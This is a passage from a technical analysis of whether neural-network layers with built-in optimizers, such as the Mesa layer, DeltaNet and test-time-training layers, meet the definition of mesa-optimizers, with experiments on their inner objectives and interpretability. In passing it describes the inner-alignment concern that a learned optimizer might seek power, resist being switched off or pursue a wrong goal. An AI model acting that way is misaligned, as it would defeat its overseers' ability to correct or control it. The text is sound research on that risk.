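The looser reading still serves most of the condition's purpose, which was to exclude things like bottle caps. We can always invent an objective for a bottle cap, such as "score 1 for doing whatever a bottle cap does", but Hubinger and colleagues point out that knowing the cap maximizes this is neither interesting nor useful. The squared error, by contrast, takes one line to write down, and we can use it to predict what the Mesa layer will do with a new sequence.

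### Who found the optimizer?

Read literally, the third condition seems to be met by a network with Mesa layers, since gradient descent selects its weights and the resulting network runs an optimization process. But Hubinger and colleagues also say that in mesa-optimization the model ends up optimizing because this is useful for its task. A network with Mesa layers optimizes because its designers built in the optimizer, which is present before training starts, when the weights are still random.

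Training influences how much the network uses the built-in optimizer, through the step sizes and regularizers that the layers learn. But learning how much to use an existing optimizer is a much smaller step than discovering one through training.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss two systems of this kind. TreeQN, an agent, learns to estimate the future reward from each action it could take. It does this with a tree search, predicting where each action would lead and then where each further action would lead from there. Its designers wrote the search, while training determines how the agent represents the situations it predicts. Universal Planning Networks plan by gradient descent on a sequence of actions. They start with a tentative plan, use a learned model to predict where it leads, and adjust the plan to end nearer the goal.

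Hubinger and colleagues offer TreeQN as an example of what a neural-network optimizer might look like, but add that it is an optimizer "by design". They say much the same about Universal Planning Networks. In both cases they then imagine a different network that learns the same procedure without anyone building it in. They had some evidence that this was possible for Universal Planning Networks, because other researchers had shown that recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, can learn optimization algorithms. This suggests that they saw built-in optimizers as models of mesa-optimizers rather than instances of them.

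AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, adds a complication. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. A separate, hand-written procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses these estimates to explore many possible continuations, mostly the better-looking ones, and then picks a move. AlphaZero as a whole clearly searches, but the search is outside the network, and training didn't find it. Gradient descent produced only the network, which evaluates positions and may or may not do any searching of its own. A Mesa layer's procedure is also hand-written, although the layer is inside the network and training adjusts the other layers around it.

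If a mesa-optimizer has to be discovered by training, two identical computations can be classified differently. Suppose training an ordinary transformer produced a circuit that ran the Mesa layer's algorithm exactly. The circuit would meet this condition and a hand-built layer doing the same arithmetic would not, even though a computation's origin can't by itself make it safe or dangerous.

An optimizer's origin affects what we know about its objective. In Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 account, programmers don't specify the mesa-objective directly. The designer of a Mesa layer does specify the squared error, though training determines the keys and values that go into it. If a mesa-objective must by definition be unspecified, Mesa layers meet the definition only partly. But it is probably better to treat the lack of a specification as a typical feature, since Hubinger and colleagues consider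 that a designer might specify the mesa-objective when they propose hard-coded optimization as a safeguard.

### A part or the whole

The term "mesa-optimizer" applies to a whole network, and a mesa-objective ranks that network's possible outputs. So even if a Mesa layer met every condition so far, the network around it would not necessarily be a mesa-optimizer with the layer's objective.

In TreeQN, the built-in search feeds directly into the agent's choice of action, so it's natural to attribute the search's objective to the agent. In a language model with Mesa layers, each layer fits its own small model by minimizing squared error and passes the result to later layers, which can use it in any way that helped during training. This inner objective ranks fast weights, and the language model doesn't choose its next word to minimize it. In this respect it resembles the base objective, which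 also ranks weights, more than it resembles a mesa-objective.

End-to-end test-time training comes closest to closing this gap, because its inner objective depends on the whole network's final predictions. But it too selects weights, rather than comparing possible next words and choosing the one that would lower its loss.

So the network contains an optimizer. Whether it counts as a mesa-optimizer, in the sense that matters for inner alignment, depends on what the rest of the network does, which we can't learn by inspecting the layer's formula.

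### Must the objective concern the world?

The definition became more pressing in 2022, when von Oswald and colleagues called their small trained transformers mesa-optimizers. Some alignment researchers took the result as strong evidence that mesa-optimizers exist in practice. Others thought it had little to do with the original worry.

The sceptics pointed out that much of this worry depends on what the objective is about. An optimizer might try to gain power or resist being switched off if that would help bring about some state of the world, but most functions have nothing to do with the state of the world. A program that minimizes $(x^2-2)^2$ finds a square root of 2, and acquiring more resources would not improve its score. Fitting a line to numbers in the input seems equally harmless.

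An objective about effects in the world is usually called consequentialist. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* gives the example of a chess program that searches far ahead. It chooses moves by their expected results, including the opponent's replies, so it's a consequentialist within the narrow domain of the board. AlphaZero meets this standard, and so do TreeQN and Universal Planning Networks, which predict the results of actions. None of the built-in layers meets it. A Mesa layer doesn't predict what will happen after it produces an output. End-to-end test-time training can train on words the network itself has generated, but its inner steps don't account for how those words might change what comes next.

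Defenders of the label replied that the published definition contains no condition about consequences. They added that if an optimizer had to have a consequentialist objective, the gradient descent that trains neural networks would no longer count as one, even though it is the standard example of a base optimizer.

This is a good reply to anyone who claims that the transformers aren't optimizers, but the sceptics could accept it. Their point was that the definition covers many harmless things, and that we learn little about a system's danger by showing that it meets the definition. That seems right, and it applies even more clearly to layers with built-in optimizers, where we can read the inner objective in the code.

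In the 2022 result, a trained transformer appears to run gradient descent. This is evidence against one part of the older argument, in which some people doubted that training would ever favour an internal optimization algorithm because it would be inefficient for a network to learn. The weaker claim, that training will favour optimizers that fit data over optimizers that pursue outcomes, is unaffected. The layers provide no evidence on either question, because their optimizer is built in rather than learned.

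### Must the objective be replaceable?

Another objection to the label starts from the difference between two kinds of program. A general program takes any function and returns its derivative, such as $2x$ for $x^2$ or $3x^2$ for $x^3$. A fixed program doubles whatever number it receives. Doubling a number gives the derivative of $x^2$ at that number, but nothing in the fixed program represents $x^2$.

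One objection is that an optimizer should be retargetable, meaning that it can accept a new objective and optimize that instead. Without this requirement, any program would count as an optimizer, because we can always make up a function that is highest when the program does what it does. On this view, the transformers of 2022 don't qualify, because they compute the gradient step for squared error and we can't give them a different loss.

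The claim that the objective is empty is too strong. We can reject made-up objectives, like the bottle cap's, because they only list the system's behaviour, whereas squared error lets us predict it. But the distinction between the two kinds of program does not depend on that claim, and it divides the layers in an unexpected way.

An engineer can easily retarget a test-time-training layer if the loss is a separate function in the code. DeltaNet needs a small change to its formula. To make it reduce the absolute error instead of the squared error, we replace the error in the update with its sign, so that errors of 3.8 and 0.1 lead to steps of the same size. In the earlier example with single numbers as keys and values, this lowers the output for query 3 from 2.76 to 0.90. We can't make this change to the Mesa layer in its present form, because its two running sums contain enough information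 to minimize the squared error but not the absolute error. A new version would have to store every key and value. The Mesa layer optimizes the most thoroughly of the three but is the hardest to retarget, because its efficiency depends on the shape of the squared error.

Defenders of the label saw the appeal of retargetability, but asked how much would have to be changeable. They asked whether it would be enough for a transformer to switch between three losses depending on its prompt, or if no prompt could make it switch, but changing one number inside the network would. If we have to change enough of a circuit, we have built a new one instead of retargeting the old one. They suggested that there may be no sharp cutoff, as with other terms in the field such as "agent".

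A Mesa layer's forget gate depends on the input, and a gate near zero almost removes the earlier key-value pairs from the objective. So the input changes what the layer optimizes, within a narrow family of squared errors. We could call that limited retargeting, or we could say that the objective stays the same and only the data change. Knowing all of the layer's code doesn't settle which description is right.

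Retargetability is also in some tension with the 2019 framework. Hubinger and colleagues treat the mesa-objective as something that a trained model has and keeps. A chatbot that tries to optimize whatever its prompt asks for is highly retargetable, but for that reason it may have no fixed mesa-objective. To fit both ideas, a mesa-optimizer would need a general search procedure and an objective of its own. The agent in the maze with the red doors has both. Its navigation skill would work equally well for reaching doors or red objects, which is why the wrong target is a serious problem. The Mesa layer has no comparable skill that it could apply to another goal.

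### Which verdicts differ

The table gives the verdicts for the main cases under the strict reading of an explicit objective. "Retargetable" means that someone could swap in a different objective without redesigning the procedure.

| System | Searches | Explicit objective | Found by training | Objective about consequences | Retargetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Doubtful | No | No | No | No |
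| DeltaNet | Yes | No | No | No | With a small change |
| Mesa layer, recursion | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mesa layer, conjugate gradients | Yes | Borderline | No | No | No |
| Test-time-training layer with a separate loss function | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| TreeQN | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Universal Planning Networks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero with tree search | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
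| Transformers trained on linear regression in 2022 | Yes, if they run gradient descent | No | Yes | No | No |

None of these systems meets every criterion. AlphaZero has nearly every feature that people fear in a mesa-optimizer, except that its programmers wrote the search. Training did produce the optimizer in the transformers of 2022, but it only performs linear regression. The built-in layers have neither an optimizer produced by training nor the kind of objective that made mesa-optimization a concern, and they differ from one another only on the remaining criteria.

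Hubinger and colleagues described TreeQN as an "optimizer by design", and the description also suits most of these layers. It implies that the network runs an optimization process, but not that it has a mesa-objective. The description is also compatible with a network having both, since a transformer full of Mesa layers could still learn some other search process.

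## Which parts of the inner objective the designer sets and which parts training sets

The designer writes the inner loss, but in most of these layers training sets the inputs and targets, and the same loss can serve very different purposes depending on them. Training also shapes the rest of the network, so the layer might be useful for reasons that have little to do with its stated loss. Writing the inner loss may therefore constrain what the network learns to optimize less than hoped.

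### Who sets what

In a test-time-training layer, training sets the gates, the step sizes and the projections that produce the keys, values and queries. *ParaTTT* (2026) describes how training does this by backpropagating through the inner updates. The base optimizer computes how a small change to the value matrix, for example, would alter every later update of the fast weights, and how those updates would alter the network's predictions. It then changes the value matrix in the direction that improves the predictions. The other layers have a similar split between what the designer sets and what training sets.

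| Layer | The designer sets | Training sets |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | Squared error on the latest pair; a matrix as the inner model; one gradient step; a start at zero | Keys, values and queries; the step size at each token |
| Mesa layer | Squared error on all pairs; a matrix as the inner model; the solver; limits on the forget gate and regularizer | Keys, values and queries; the gates at each token; the regularizer |
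| Test-time-training layers | Squared error or dot product; a small neural network as the inner model; gradient steps, sometimes with momentum | Keys, values and queries; step sizes and gates; the starting fast weights |
| End-to-end test-time training | Next-token loss; which weights change during reading; how often they change | The starting values of those weights; all the weights that stay fixed |

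Training sets most of the numbers. In the largest MesaNet, each head produces its keys, values and queries with three matrices of 128 by 1,536 entries, for a total of about 590,000 trained numbers. The regularizer adds another 128. Training also sets how each key is blended with those of the three tokens before it. For each head, the designers set the formula and a handful of rules, such as scaling every key to length one.

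Von Oswald and colleagues make the same distinction. They relate their layer to mesa-optimization because training on next-token prediction produces the objectives that the layer optimizes, though not the optimizer.

### One formula, many tasks

Suppose training gives one head of a Mesa layer the same key and query at every token. The head then returns roughly the average of the values so far, because that is close to the best linear fit. If another head's key represents the previous token, while its value and query both represent the current one, the head learns which token tends to follow which. After reading "Maria dropped the cup and Maria", it would return something like "dropped". If a third head's values were all zero, its inner loss would be exactly zero at every token and it would contribute nothing to the network.

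All three heads minimize the same squared error. The third shows that ordinary training doesn't reward a low inner loss. MesaNet's base objective is the next-token loss alone, so the base optimizer will make the inner problem easy, hard or pointless if that helps with prediction.

The formula does limit what a head can do with its keys and values. We can write the Mesa layer's output, leaving out forgetting, as

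$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i\,(k_i^\top x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the corrected query. The output is always a weighted sum of the values so far, and the weights don't depend on the values. Doubling every value doubles the output. A head therefore can't compare two values and return the larger, for example, although later layers could do this with its output. DeltaNet has the same limitation. In both layers, the designer constrains the form of the computation quite tightly and its content hardly at all.

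### Layers that work with the objective reversed

If the inner loss describes what a layer is for, making the layer worse at reducing that loss should harm the network. Liu and colleagues tested this on LaCT, which updates its fast weights in large batches, and ViTTT, a related layer for images. Both use small networks as their inner models. They tested a language model with 760 million parameters, a smaller model that predicts how a scene looks from a new viewpoint, and an image classifier.

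Experiments tested a common view of these layers, in which the inner updates store associations between keys and values and the query retrieves them. One experiment replaced gradient descent in the inner loop with gradient ascent, so that every update increased the inner loss. These models were trained from scratch, so the other weights could adapt. Another experiment used the key in place of the query when reading out the result.

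| Model | Language: perplexity (lower is better) | New viewpoints: image quality in decibels (higher is better) | Image classification: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Neither change did much harm, and the language model did slightly better with both. Liu and colleagues also gave trained models extra inner gradient steps during use, without changing anything else. This lowered the inner loss but made the models worse at their tasks. When they plotted the keys and queries of a trained viewpoint model, the two formed clearly separate clusters, although a store of associations should work best when the queries resemble the keys it was trained on.

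They conclude that these layers are better understood as a learned form of linear attention, and do not memorize keys and values at all. The experiments do show that the stated loss is a poor guide to what LaCT and ViTTT do. Whether they show more than that, and whether the result applies to other layers, depends on the loss function.

### Why the sign doesn't matter under a dot product

LaCT and ViTTT both use the dot-product loss. For any inner model $g$ with fast weights $W$, this is

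$$\ell(W; k, v) = -v^\top g(k; W).$$

Reversing the sign of the loss is the same as reversing the sign of the value:

$$-\ell(W; k, v) = v^\top g(k; W) = \ell(W; k, -v).$$

So gradient ascent with the values $v$ makes the same updates as gradient descent with the values $-v$. This holds for every fast weight in the inner model, however many layers it has. The network computes its values with a trained matrix, and negating that matrix negates all the values. So for every network that uses descent, there is another that uses ascent and produces identical outputs.

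This makes the result much less surprising. The ascent models may still store associations, but with values of the opposite sign to those in the loss. During ascent, the inner loss rises if we measure it against $v$ and falls if we measure it against $-v$.

The symmetry also suggests how much results vary by chance. Training normally starts from random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative. If nothing else in the layer treats positive and negative values differently, ascent and descent runs should do equally well on average. The 0.24 difference between 16.43 and 16.19 would then be due to chance, and differences of about that size elsewhere in these experiments would mean little. Liu and colleagues report only one figure per model, so we can't check this directly.

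The experiment with extra inner steps has a similar weakness. The dot-product loss has no minimum, so a lower loss doesn't imply a more accurate fit. If the inner model is a single matrix, a second step on the same token repeats the same update. Liu and colleagues attribute the harm to a mismatch between the changed layer and the rest of the network, which learned to work with a certain number of steps. That is probably right, but such a mismatch could also harm a network whose layer really did store associations.

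A layer that uses keys in place of queries can still retrieve information by looking up what earlier tokens with similar keys were associated with. Tandon and colleagues also found that removing the separate query from their test-time-training layers made little difference, which suggests that the query matters little in more than one design.

### Why it does matter under squared error

DeltaNet, the Mesa layer, Titans and Atlas all use squared error. Expanding half the squared error for a matrix $\Phi$ gives

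$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|v - \Phi k\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\|v\|^2 - v^\top \Phi k + \tfrac{1}{2}\|\Phi k\|^2.$$

The middle term is the dot-product loss, and reversing the value reverses its sign. The last term doesn't contain the value, so no choice of values can reverse its sign. Reversing the key doesn't change the sign either, because the key appears twice in that term and the two signs cancel.

We can see the effect in what the table returns for a key of length one. Under the ordinary delta rule, the new answer is $1-\beta_t$ times the old one plus $\beta_t$ times the value. With gradient ascent and reversed values, it is

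$$\Phi_t k_t = (1+\beta_t)\,p_t + \beta_t v_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the old answer. Both rules add the same new content, but the ordinary rule shrinks the old content and the reversed rule amplifies it. If the same key appears 50 times with a step size of 0.1, the ordinary rule reduces the original content to about half a percent of its size. The reversed rule multiplies it by about 117.

In the earlier example, where each value is twice its key and the query is 3, the two rules give similar outputs after one pass, 2.76 for the ordinary rule and 3.24 for the reversed rule. After ten passes, the ordinary rule gives 5.99, close to the correct answer of 6, and the reversed rule gives about 444. A forget gate could prevent this runaway growth by shrinking the whole table at each token, and the network could also learn very small step sizes, but neither would restore the error correction.

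Reversal makes even less sense for the Mesa layer, which solves directly for the minimum of its loss. The loss rises without limit in every direction, so it has no maximum. If we reverse only the squared errors and keep the penalty on large fast weights, a minimum exists only when the penalty outweighs the data in every direction. In the running example, the data contribute 5 and the penalty contributes 1, so no minimum exists.

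Von Oswald and colleagues ran into the same limit when they tried to make a small MesaNet track parity, which is whether a string of bits has had an odd or even number of 1s so far. Other layers can track parity if their forget gate can be negative, because the stored table can then change sign at each 1. In a Mesa layer, a negative gate gives some past errors a negative weight, so the layer can lower its loss by making those errors larger, and the inner problem may have no solution.

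They avoided this by keeping the regularizer above 49. The training strings had at most 40 bits and every key had length one, so the data could never outweigh the penalty. The network learned parity perfectly, but with such a large regularizer the layer is close to linear attention, and von Oswald and colleagues call the solution more of a bug than a feature. The designer's limits on gates and regularizers help make the inner objective a genuine optimization problem, and without them training could push the layer to a point where it no longer solves one.

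*Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (2026), a follow-up paper, formalizes a symmetry that bears on how to interpret the ascent experiment. It also distinguishes retraining a network from changing one that is already trained. Retraining shows whether some network could work with the altered layer. To find out whether a particular network relies on a feature of its layer, we have to change that feature and leave the other weights alone. The paper does this by removing the prediction term from trained models. In the delta rule, this term is $\Phi_{t-1}k_t$, and removing it turns error correction into simple addition.

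### Rewriting the layer as linear attention

Liu and colleagues support their interpretation with a theorem. Suppose the inner model ends in a matrix $\Phi$, with any network in front of it, and let $h_t(x)$ be the output of that front part after the update at token $t$. By the chain rule, one gradient step changes the matrix by

$$\Phi_t = \Phi_{t-1} + u_t\,h_{t-1}(k_t)^\top, \qquad u_t = -\beta\,\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial g}.$$

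Here $\partial \ell_t/\partial g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the inner model's output. Adding up the steps and applying the result to the query gives

$$o_t = \Phi_0 h_t(q_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{t} u_i\,\big(h_{i-1}(k_i)^\top h_t(q_t)\big).$$

The sum has the form of linear attention, with $u_i$ as the values, $h_{i-1}(k_i)$ as the keys and $h_t(q_t)$ as the query. Adding momentum keeps this form, since it only rescales each $u_i$.

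The algebra is correct, but its significance depends on $u_i$. Under the dot-product loss, $u_i$ is $\beta v_i$, so the layer adds each value to the table regardless of what the table already contains. Under squared error, $u_i$ is $\beta$ times the error, which depends on every earlier pair. The theorem therefore applies to DeltaNet as well. In our example, DeltaNet is linear attention with values 0.2 and 0.36, where plain linear attention would have 0.2 and 0.4. But finding the 0.36 requires computing the table's prediction and subtracting it, so what the theorem treats as DeltaNet's values already include the error correction.

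A similar problem arises if the inner updates also change the hidden layers at the front of the inner model, because the keys and query in the formula then depend on the earlier text. Liu and colleagues point out that the output is then no longer a simple weighted sum over past tokens, so the layer can't use the fast parallel methods that work for ordinary linear attention. They still count the layer as linear attention in a broader sense.

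Like Atlas, LaCT also orthogonalizes its updates, which evens out their size in different directions. To fit this into the formula, Liu and colleagues orthogonalize each key-value term separately and add up the results. This isn't exact in general, because orthogonalization isn't linear. For example, doubling a matrix doesn't change the result of orthogonalizing it.

### What the simplification costs

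If LaCT is really linear attention, removing the components that linear attention doesn't need should not hurt performance much. Liu and colleagues removed one component at a time and trained a new language model after each change. Each row of the table includes all the changes above it.

| Change | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original LaCT | 16.43 |
| Update only the last layer of the inner network | 15.93 |
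| Stop normalizing the fast weights | 16.31 |
| Replace the inner network with a single matrix | 16.23 |
| Remove learned step sizes | 16.12 |
| Remove momentum | 15.97 |
| Remove orthogonalization, leaving linear attention | 16.80 |

The paper gives two figures for the total performance gap between linear attention and the full test-time-training model. Its results section gives about 0.4, the difference between linear attention and the original LaCT (16.80 against 16.43). Its introduction gives 0.87, which matches the difference between linear attention and the best model in the table, a variant that updates only the last layer (16.80 against 15.93). The introduction's figure for the viewpoint task, 0.24 decibels, also matches the difference between those two models.

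The smaller figure measures how much worse LaCT as published performs when it is simplified. The larger one is a better estimate of how much an inner optimizer can improve linear attention, because it uses the best optimizer found. Both are small, since 0.87 is an increase of about 5%.

Almost all of that 5% comes from the last row. An inner model with a single matrix, a fixed step size and no momentum reached a perplexity of 15.97, almost level with the best, and removing orthogonalization then raised it by 0.83. The deeper network did help in the viewpoint task, but it and the momentum, which the storage view was meant to justify, made almost no difference to the language model. Orthogonalization, the only component that clearly mattered here, is part of the optimizer and fits the linear-attention formula least well.

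### How much the Mesa layer's solution matters

MesaNet allows a more direct test of whether solving the inner problem helps, because more solver steps bring the layer closer to the exact solution.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a model of about a billion parameters with 30 solver steps, then ran it with fewer. Its predictions got worse, especially late in the text, where the equations are harder to solve. Loosening the solver's stopping rule instead made predictions worse by about the same amount at every position. This is the opposite of the LaCT result, where a lower inner loss went with worse performance. But both results could have the same explanation, since each model ran with a different number of steps than it had in training.

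Von Oswald and colleagues removed this ambiguity by training models of about 400 million parameters with fewer steps. Loss rose slightly and evenly across the text when they reduced the number of steps from 30, and rose substantially only when they cut it to about five. So solving the inner problem well does help the network, even when the other weights can adapt to a worse solution during training. Most of the benefit comes from about the first ten steps.

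Von Oswald and colleagues trained billion-parameter models that differed only in this type of layer. Perplexity was 10.99 for gated linear attention, 10.89 for Gated DeltaNet and 10.83 for the Mesa layer. Layers that fit their context more thoroughly had lower perplexity, but the best and worst differed by only about 1.5%. The Mesa layer's advantage was larger on tests that require finding facts in a passage, where it averaged 41.8% against 39.6% for gated linear attention, but an ordinary transformer scored 52.3%.

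The designer gives every head in a MesaNet the same solver, but training makes the heads differ in how many solver steps they need and how much those steps change their output. The heads that forget almost nothing usually need the most steps. Yet their output tends to point in nearly the same direction as it would with no solver steps, when the layer is just gated linear attention.

### How far the stated objective describes each layer

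For linear attention, LaCT and ViTTT, the stated objective correctly gives the update but describes little else. The network works equally well with the opposite objective, and nothing in the layer pushes it toward an accurate fit. Treating the inner loss as the layer's goal would therefore mean accepting that a network with the reverse goal behaves identically.

The squared error describes DeltaNet better because we can observe the behavior it implies. The layer stops writing a pair once it predicts that pair correctly. But training controls the step size, and with very small steps the corrections become negligible and DeltaNet behaves like linear attention. The description can therefore fit some heads and tokens better than others.

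The Mesa layer fits its stated objective most closely. Given the keys, values, gates and regularizer, the minimum of the loss determines the fast weights, up to the solver's small error. Here too, training could set a large regularizer and make the layer almost equivalent to linear attention, but the solver experiments show that trained networks use the full solution to some extent.

Titans and Atlas are harder to judge. Liu and colleagues did not test them, because no implementations were available, but expected their results to extend to both, since both end in a matrix as the theorem requires. The rewriting does extend to them, but the ascent result may not, because both designs use squared error, for which the argument that the values absorb the sign fails. Training a Titans model with gradient ascent would be a good test. If it worked as well as the original, the network would have to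 be working without error correction. If it failed, the squared error would describe something the network needs.

End-to-end test-time training falls outside the theorem. It is the only design in which training doesn't choose the targets, because they are the actual next tokens. Training can prepare the starting weights so that a few inner gradient steps have useful effects, but it can't change what counts as a correct prediction. The designer's choice of loss therefore constrains the content of the inner objective as well as its form. In the other layers, the loss specifies how to fit the targets, but the targets are vectors that only the trained network defines.

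## Whether a built-in optimizer makes the network easier to inspect

Training determines what the keys and values contain, but we can read the procedure that each Mesa layer follows in the network's source code, before anyone has studied the trained network. We know much less about a newly trained transformer.

### One layer instead of a chain

In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues compared two ways for a network to find a least-squares fit. An ordinary transformer would have to spread the computation over many layers. Its early layers would copy neighbouring elements of the sequence into a single representation, so that each input sat next to its target. Later layers would gradually turn the current input into the corrected query, $(H+\Lambda)^{-1}q$, and a final layer would take one gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues showed how to build such a chain from linear attention, but it reaches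 the exact answer only in the limit of infinitely many layers. Nothing marks any one of these layers as part of a regression, so a researcher would have to guess what algorithm they jointly carry out and test the guess with measurements at each layer.

The Mesa layer does everything except the copying in one step, using an algorithm that its designers wrote down. Its formula also gives the keys, values and queries what von Oswald and colleagues call a "precise, interpretable role" in the fit.

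The copying is an important exception. The 2023 experiments included a compact network with one softmax attention layer followed by one Mesa layer. A linear readout could recover the previous sequence element from the first layer's output, much as in ordinary transformers with seven attention layers. The network therefore still had to learn during training to assemble the pairs that the Mesa layer fits, and a researcher would still have to work out what those pairs are.

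The argument is also weaker for language models. A MesaNet alternates many Mesa layers with the same feed-forward layers that a transformer has, and the feed-forward layers are no easier to interpret than before. A researcher may have fewer steps to decipher inside each Mesa layer, but still has to work out how dozens of heads in successive layers interact.

### What we can read from a Mesa layer

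The formula lets us compute the layer's answer to any query, including ones that never occurred in the text. In the small example with two-dimensional keys, the context pairs the key (1, 0) with the value 2 and the key (1, 1) with the value 3, and the regularizer is 1. The fitted map is then (1.4, 0.8), so the layer predicts 1.4 for the first key and 2.2 for the second.

The inner loss is just as easy to compute. The two errors, 0.6 and 0.8, contribute 0.5 to the loss, and the penalty on large fast weights contributes 1.3, so most of the loss in this example comes from the regularizer. MesaNet doesn't compute the fitted map while it runs, but an engineer can calculate it at any token from the two running sums and the regularizer. But a low inner loss doesn't necessarily mean the layer is useful, as Liu and colleagues showed for other layers in experiments with extra inner steps.

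Unlike DeltaNet, MesaNet also lets researchers measure how many solver steps each head needs at each token. This number depends largely on the condition number of $H+\Lambda$, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. In the example, the eigenvalues are about 3.6 and 1.4, so the condition number is about 2.6. In a trained MesaNet, von Oswald and colleagues found that the condition number was large and kept growing in the few heads that need more and more steps, and stayed low in the others.

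Step counts are little evidence of what a head has learned, because the solver's equations, $(H+\Lambda)x = q$, contain the keys and the query but not the values. Two heads with the same keys, queries, gates and regularizer would need the same number of steps even if one predicted the next word and the other predicted its grammatical role. A growing count suggests that the keys are concentrated in some directions and nearly absent from others, which is useful for finding numerical problems but doesn't identify the task.

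### Tracing an output to earlier tokens

For a closer look at one output, we can divide it among the tokens that produced it. The Mesa layer's output is an exact weighted sum of past values, and with forgetting included the sum is

$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \zeta_{ti}\,(k_i^\top x_t)\,v_i,$$

where $x_t$ is the corrected query and $\zeta_{ti}$ is the fraction of token $i$'s contribution that the forget gates have left in place. (For simplicity, the formula leaves out the gate that sets how strongly the layer writes each token.) In the example, the corrected query for (1, 0) is (0.4, −0.2), so the first pair gets a weight of 0.4 and the second a weight of 0.2.

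| Pair | Weight | Contribution to the output | Fall in the output if we remove the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) with 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| (1, 1) with 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The contributions add up to the output, 1.4. The last column shows the effect of removing each token, which is an equally exact measure of how much the token mattered but gives a different result. The first pair contributes more than the second, yet removing either one lowers the output by the same amount, because removing a pair also changes $H$, which changes the corrected query and so the weight on the other pair.

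Linear attention doesn't have this complication. *TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) analyses memories that add up key-value products in a single matrix, as linear attention does. Each stored item is a separate term, so subtracting one leaves the other contributions unchanged. The Mesa layer loses this independence because it corrects for overlap between keys. DeltaNet's output is also an exact weighted sum of past values, but the weight on each token depends on the keys that came after it.

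The method fails when the fast weights are those of a neural network. Suppose the output is the product of two fast weights that both start at 1. One token raises the first weight to 2 and another raises the second to 3, so the output rises from 1 to 6. Alone, the first token would have added 1 and the second would have added 2. The remaining 2 comes from their combination, and assigning it to either token requires an extra convention. Rewriting these layers as linear attention doesn't solve the problem if their hidden layers change while the network reads the context.

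Even in a Mesa layer, these contributions come from positions in the text, not from individual words. By the tenth block, the vector at the position of "cup" may also contain information about "Maria" and "dropped", so we have to follow influence through every layer to trace an answer back to the input.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that combine attention with Gated DeltaNet. It scores a fixed response twice, once with the original text and once with the words under study masked. It then works backwards through the network, dividing the difference in the response's log-probability among those words. Gated DeltaNet needs its own rule because its keys, values, queries and gates all change together between the two runs. The rule splits the combined effects in two orders and averages the results. The shares always add up to the measured difference, but many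 other divisions would also add up to it.

Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with an earlier method, FlashTrace, on Qwen3.5-9B, a model with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. One test used 48 questions that require combining facts from several passages. With DeltaTrace, the highest-ranked sentences, up to 30% of the text, included every supporting fact for 95.8% of the questions, compared with 58.3% for FlashTrace. Another test masked the highest-ranked words first and measured how quickly the response became less probable. DeltaTrace did better on 9 of 13 tasks. These results are for the whole model, so they don't show how accurately DeltaTrace traces influence through the DeltaNet layers alone.

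### What the fast weights leave out

*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that calculating token contributions requires the individual keys and values, which linear attention and similar mechanisms give up to keep their state compact.

A MesaNet head with keys and values of 128 entries each produces about 524,000 numbers over a text of 2,048 tokens, but its two running sums contain about 24,600 distinct numbers, however long the text is. Many different sets of keys and values would give exactly the same sums, so we can't work out from the fast weights alone which tokens produced them.

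Overlap between keys makes the contents even harder to separate. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) explains that in a plain matrix memory, every other stored value interferes in proportion to the overlap between its key and the query. The capacity bound of Abdulla and colleagues implies that with 2,048 keys of length one and 128 entries each, the squared overlaps between a key and all the others add up to at least 15 on average, compared with 1 for a key's overlap with itself. The forget gates reduce the interference by shrinking older items, and the Mesa layer corrects for some of it, but neither can restore discarded information.

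Researchers can get around this by recording the keys and values as the network reads, or by running the same text again. This uses some of the memory that the design was meant to save, which hardly matters in a laboratory but would matter more when monitoring a deployed model over very long texts.

### What the layers turn out to do

We can record every key and value, but training determines what these numbers mean. To find out, researchers have to intervene in a trained network and see what changes. We found no interpretability studies of trained Mesa, Titans or Atlas layers apart from the solver measurements in MesaNet. The closest evidence comes from Gated DeltaNet and from Mamba, whose memory resembles linear attention with a forget gate.

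*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) examines how small networks recall a value that appeared next to a key earlier in the text. Transformers solved this task completely, and Mamba and DeltaNet came close. In Mamba, causal interventions showed that the crucial step of linking each key to its value happens in the short convolution, which blends each token with the few before it, and not in the recurrent memory, where one might expect it. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) describes a similar theoretical circuit, in which the convolution forms pairs of neighbouring tokens and the memory stores them. MesaNet also blends each key with those of the three previous tokens, so part of its computation could also happen outside the least-squares fit.

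In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) studied much larger models that combine recurrent layers with softmax attention. Each prompt listed eight pairs of words, such as "mango=wood", and the model then had to give the value for one key. One might expect the Gated DeltaNet layers to store the list, since their inner objective is to predict values from keys.

In Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, when the model answered a question about a list, the fast weights in one block of layers carried the identity of the word in the question. This block, called the Address block, consists of the three Gated DeltaNet layers just before an important attention layer, which used that information to find the right entry in the list. The experiment used two prompts with the same list but different questions. Copying the block's output at the final token from one run into the other made the model answer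 the question from the other prompt in 99% of cases. Copying the block's fast weights just before the final token had the same effect, while copying those of the two earlier blocks tested had none.

Without the first three Gated DeltaNet layers, accuracy fell from 100% to 1%. It returned to 100% when Zeng and colleagues replaced them with a fixed linear map that handles each token separately, so the task didn't require memory in these layers. Their memory did matter for ordinary text, where the replacement raised perplexity from 10.6 to 44.7.

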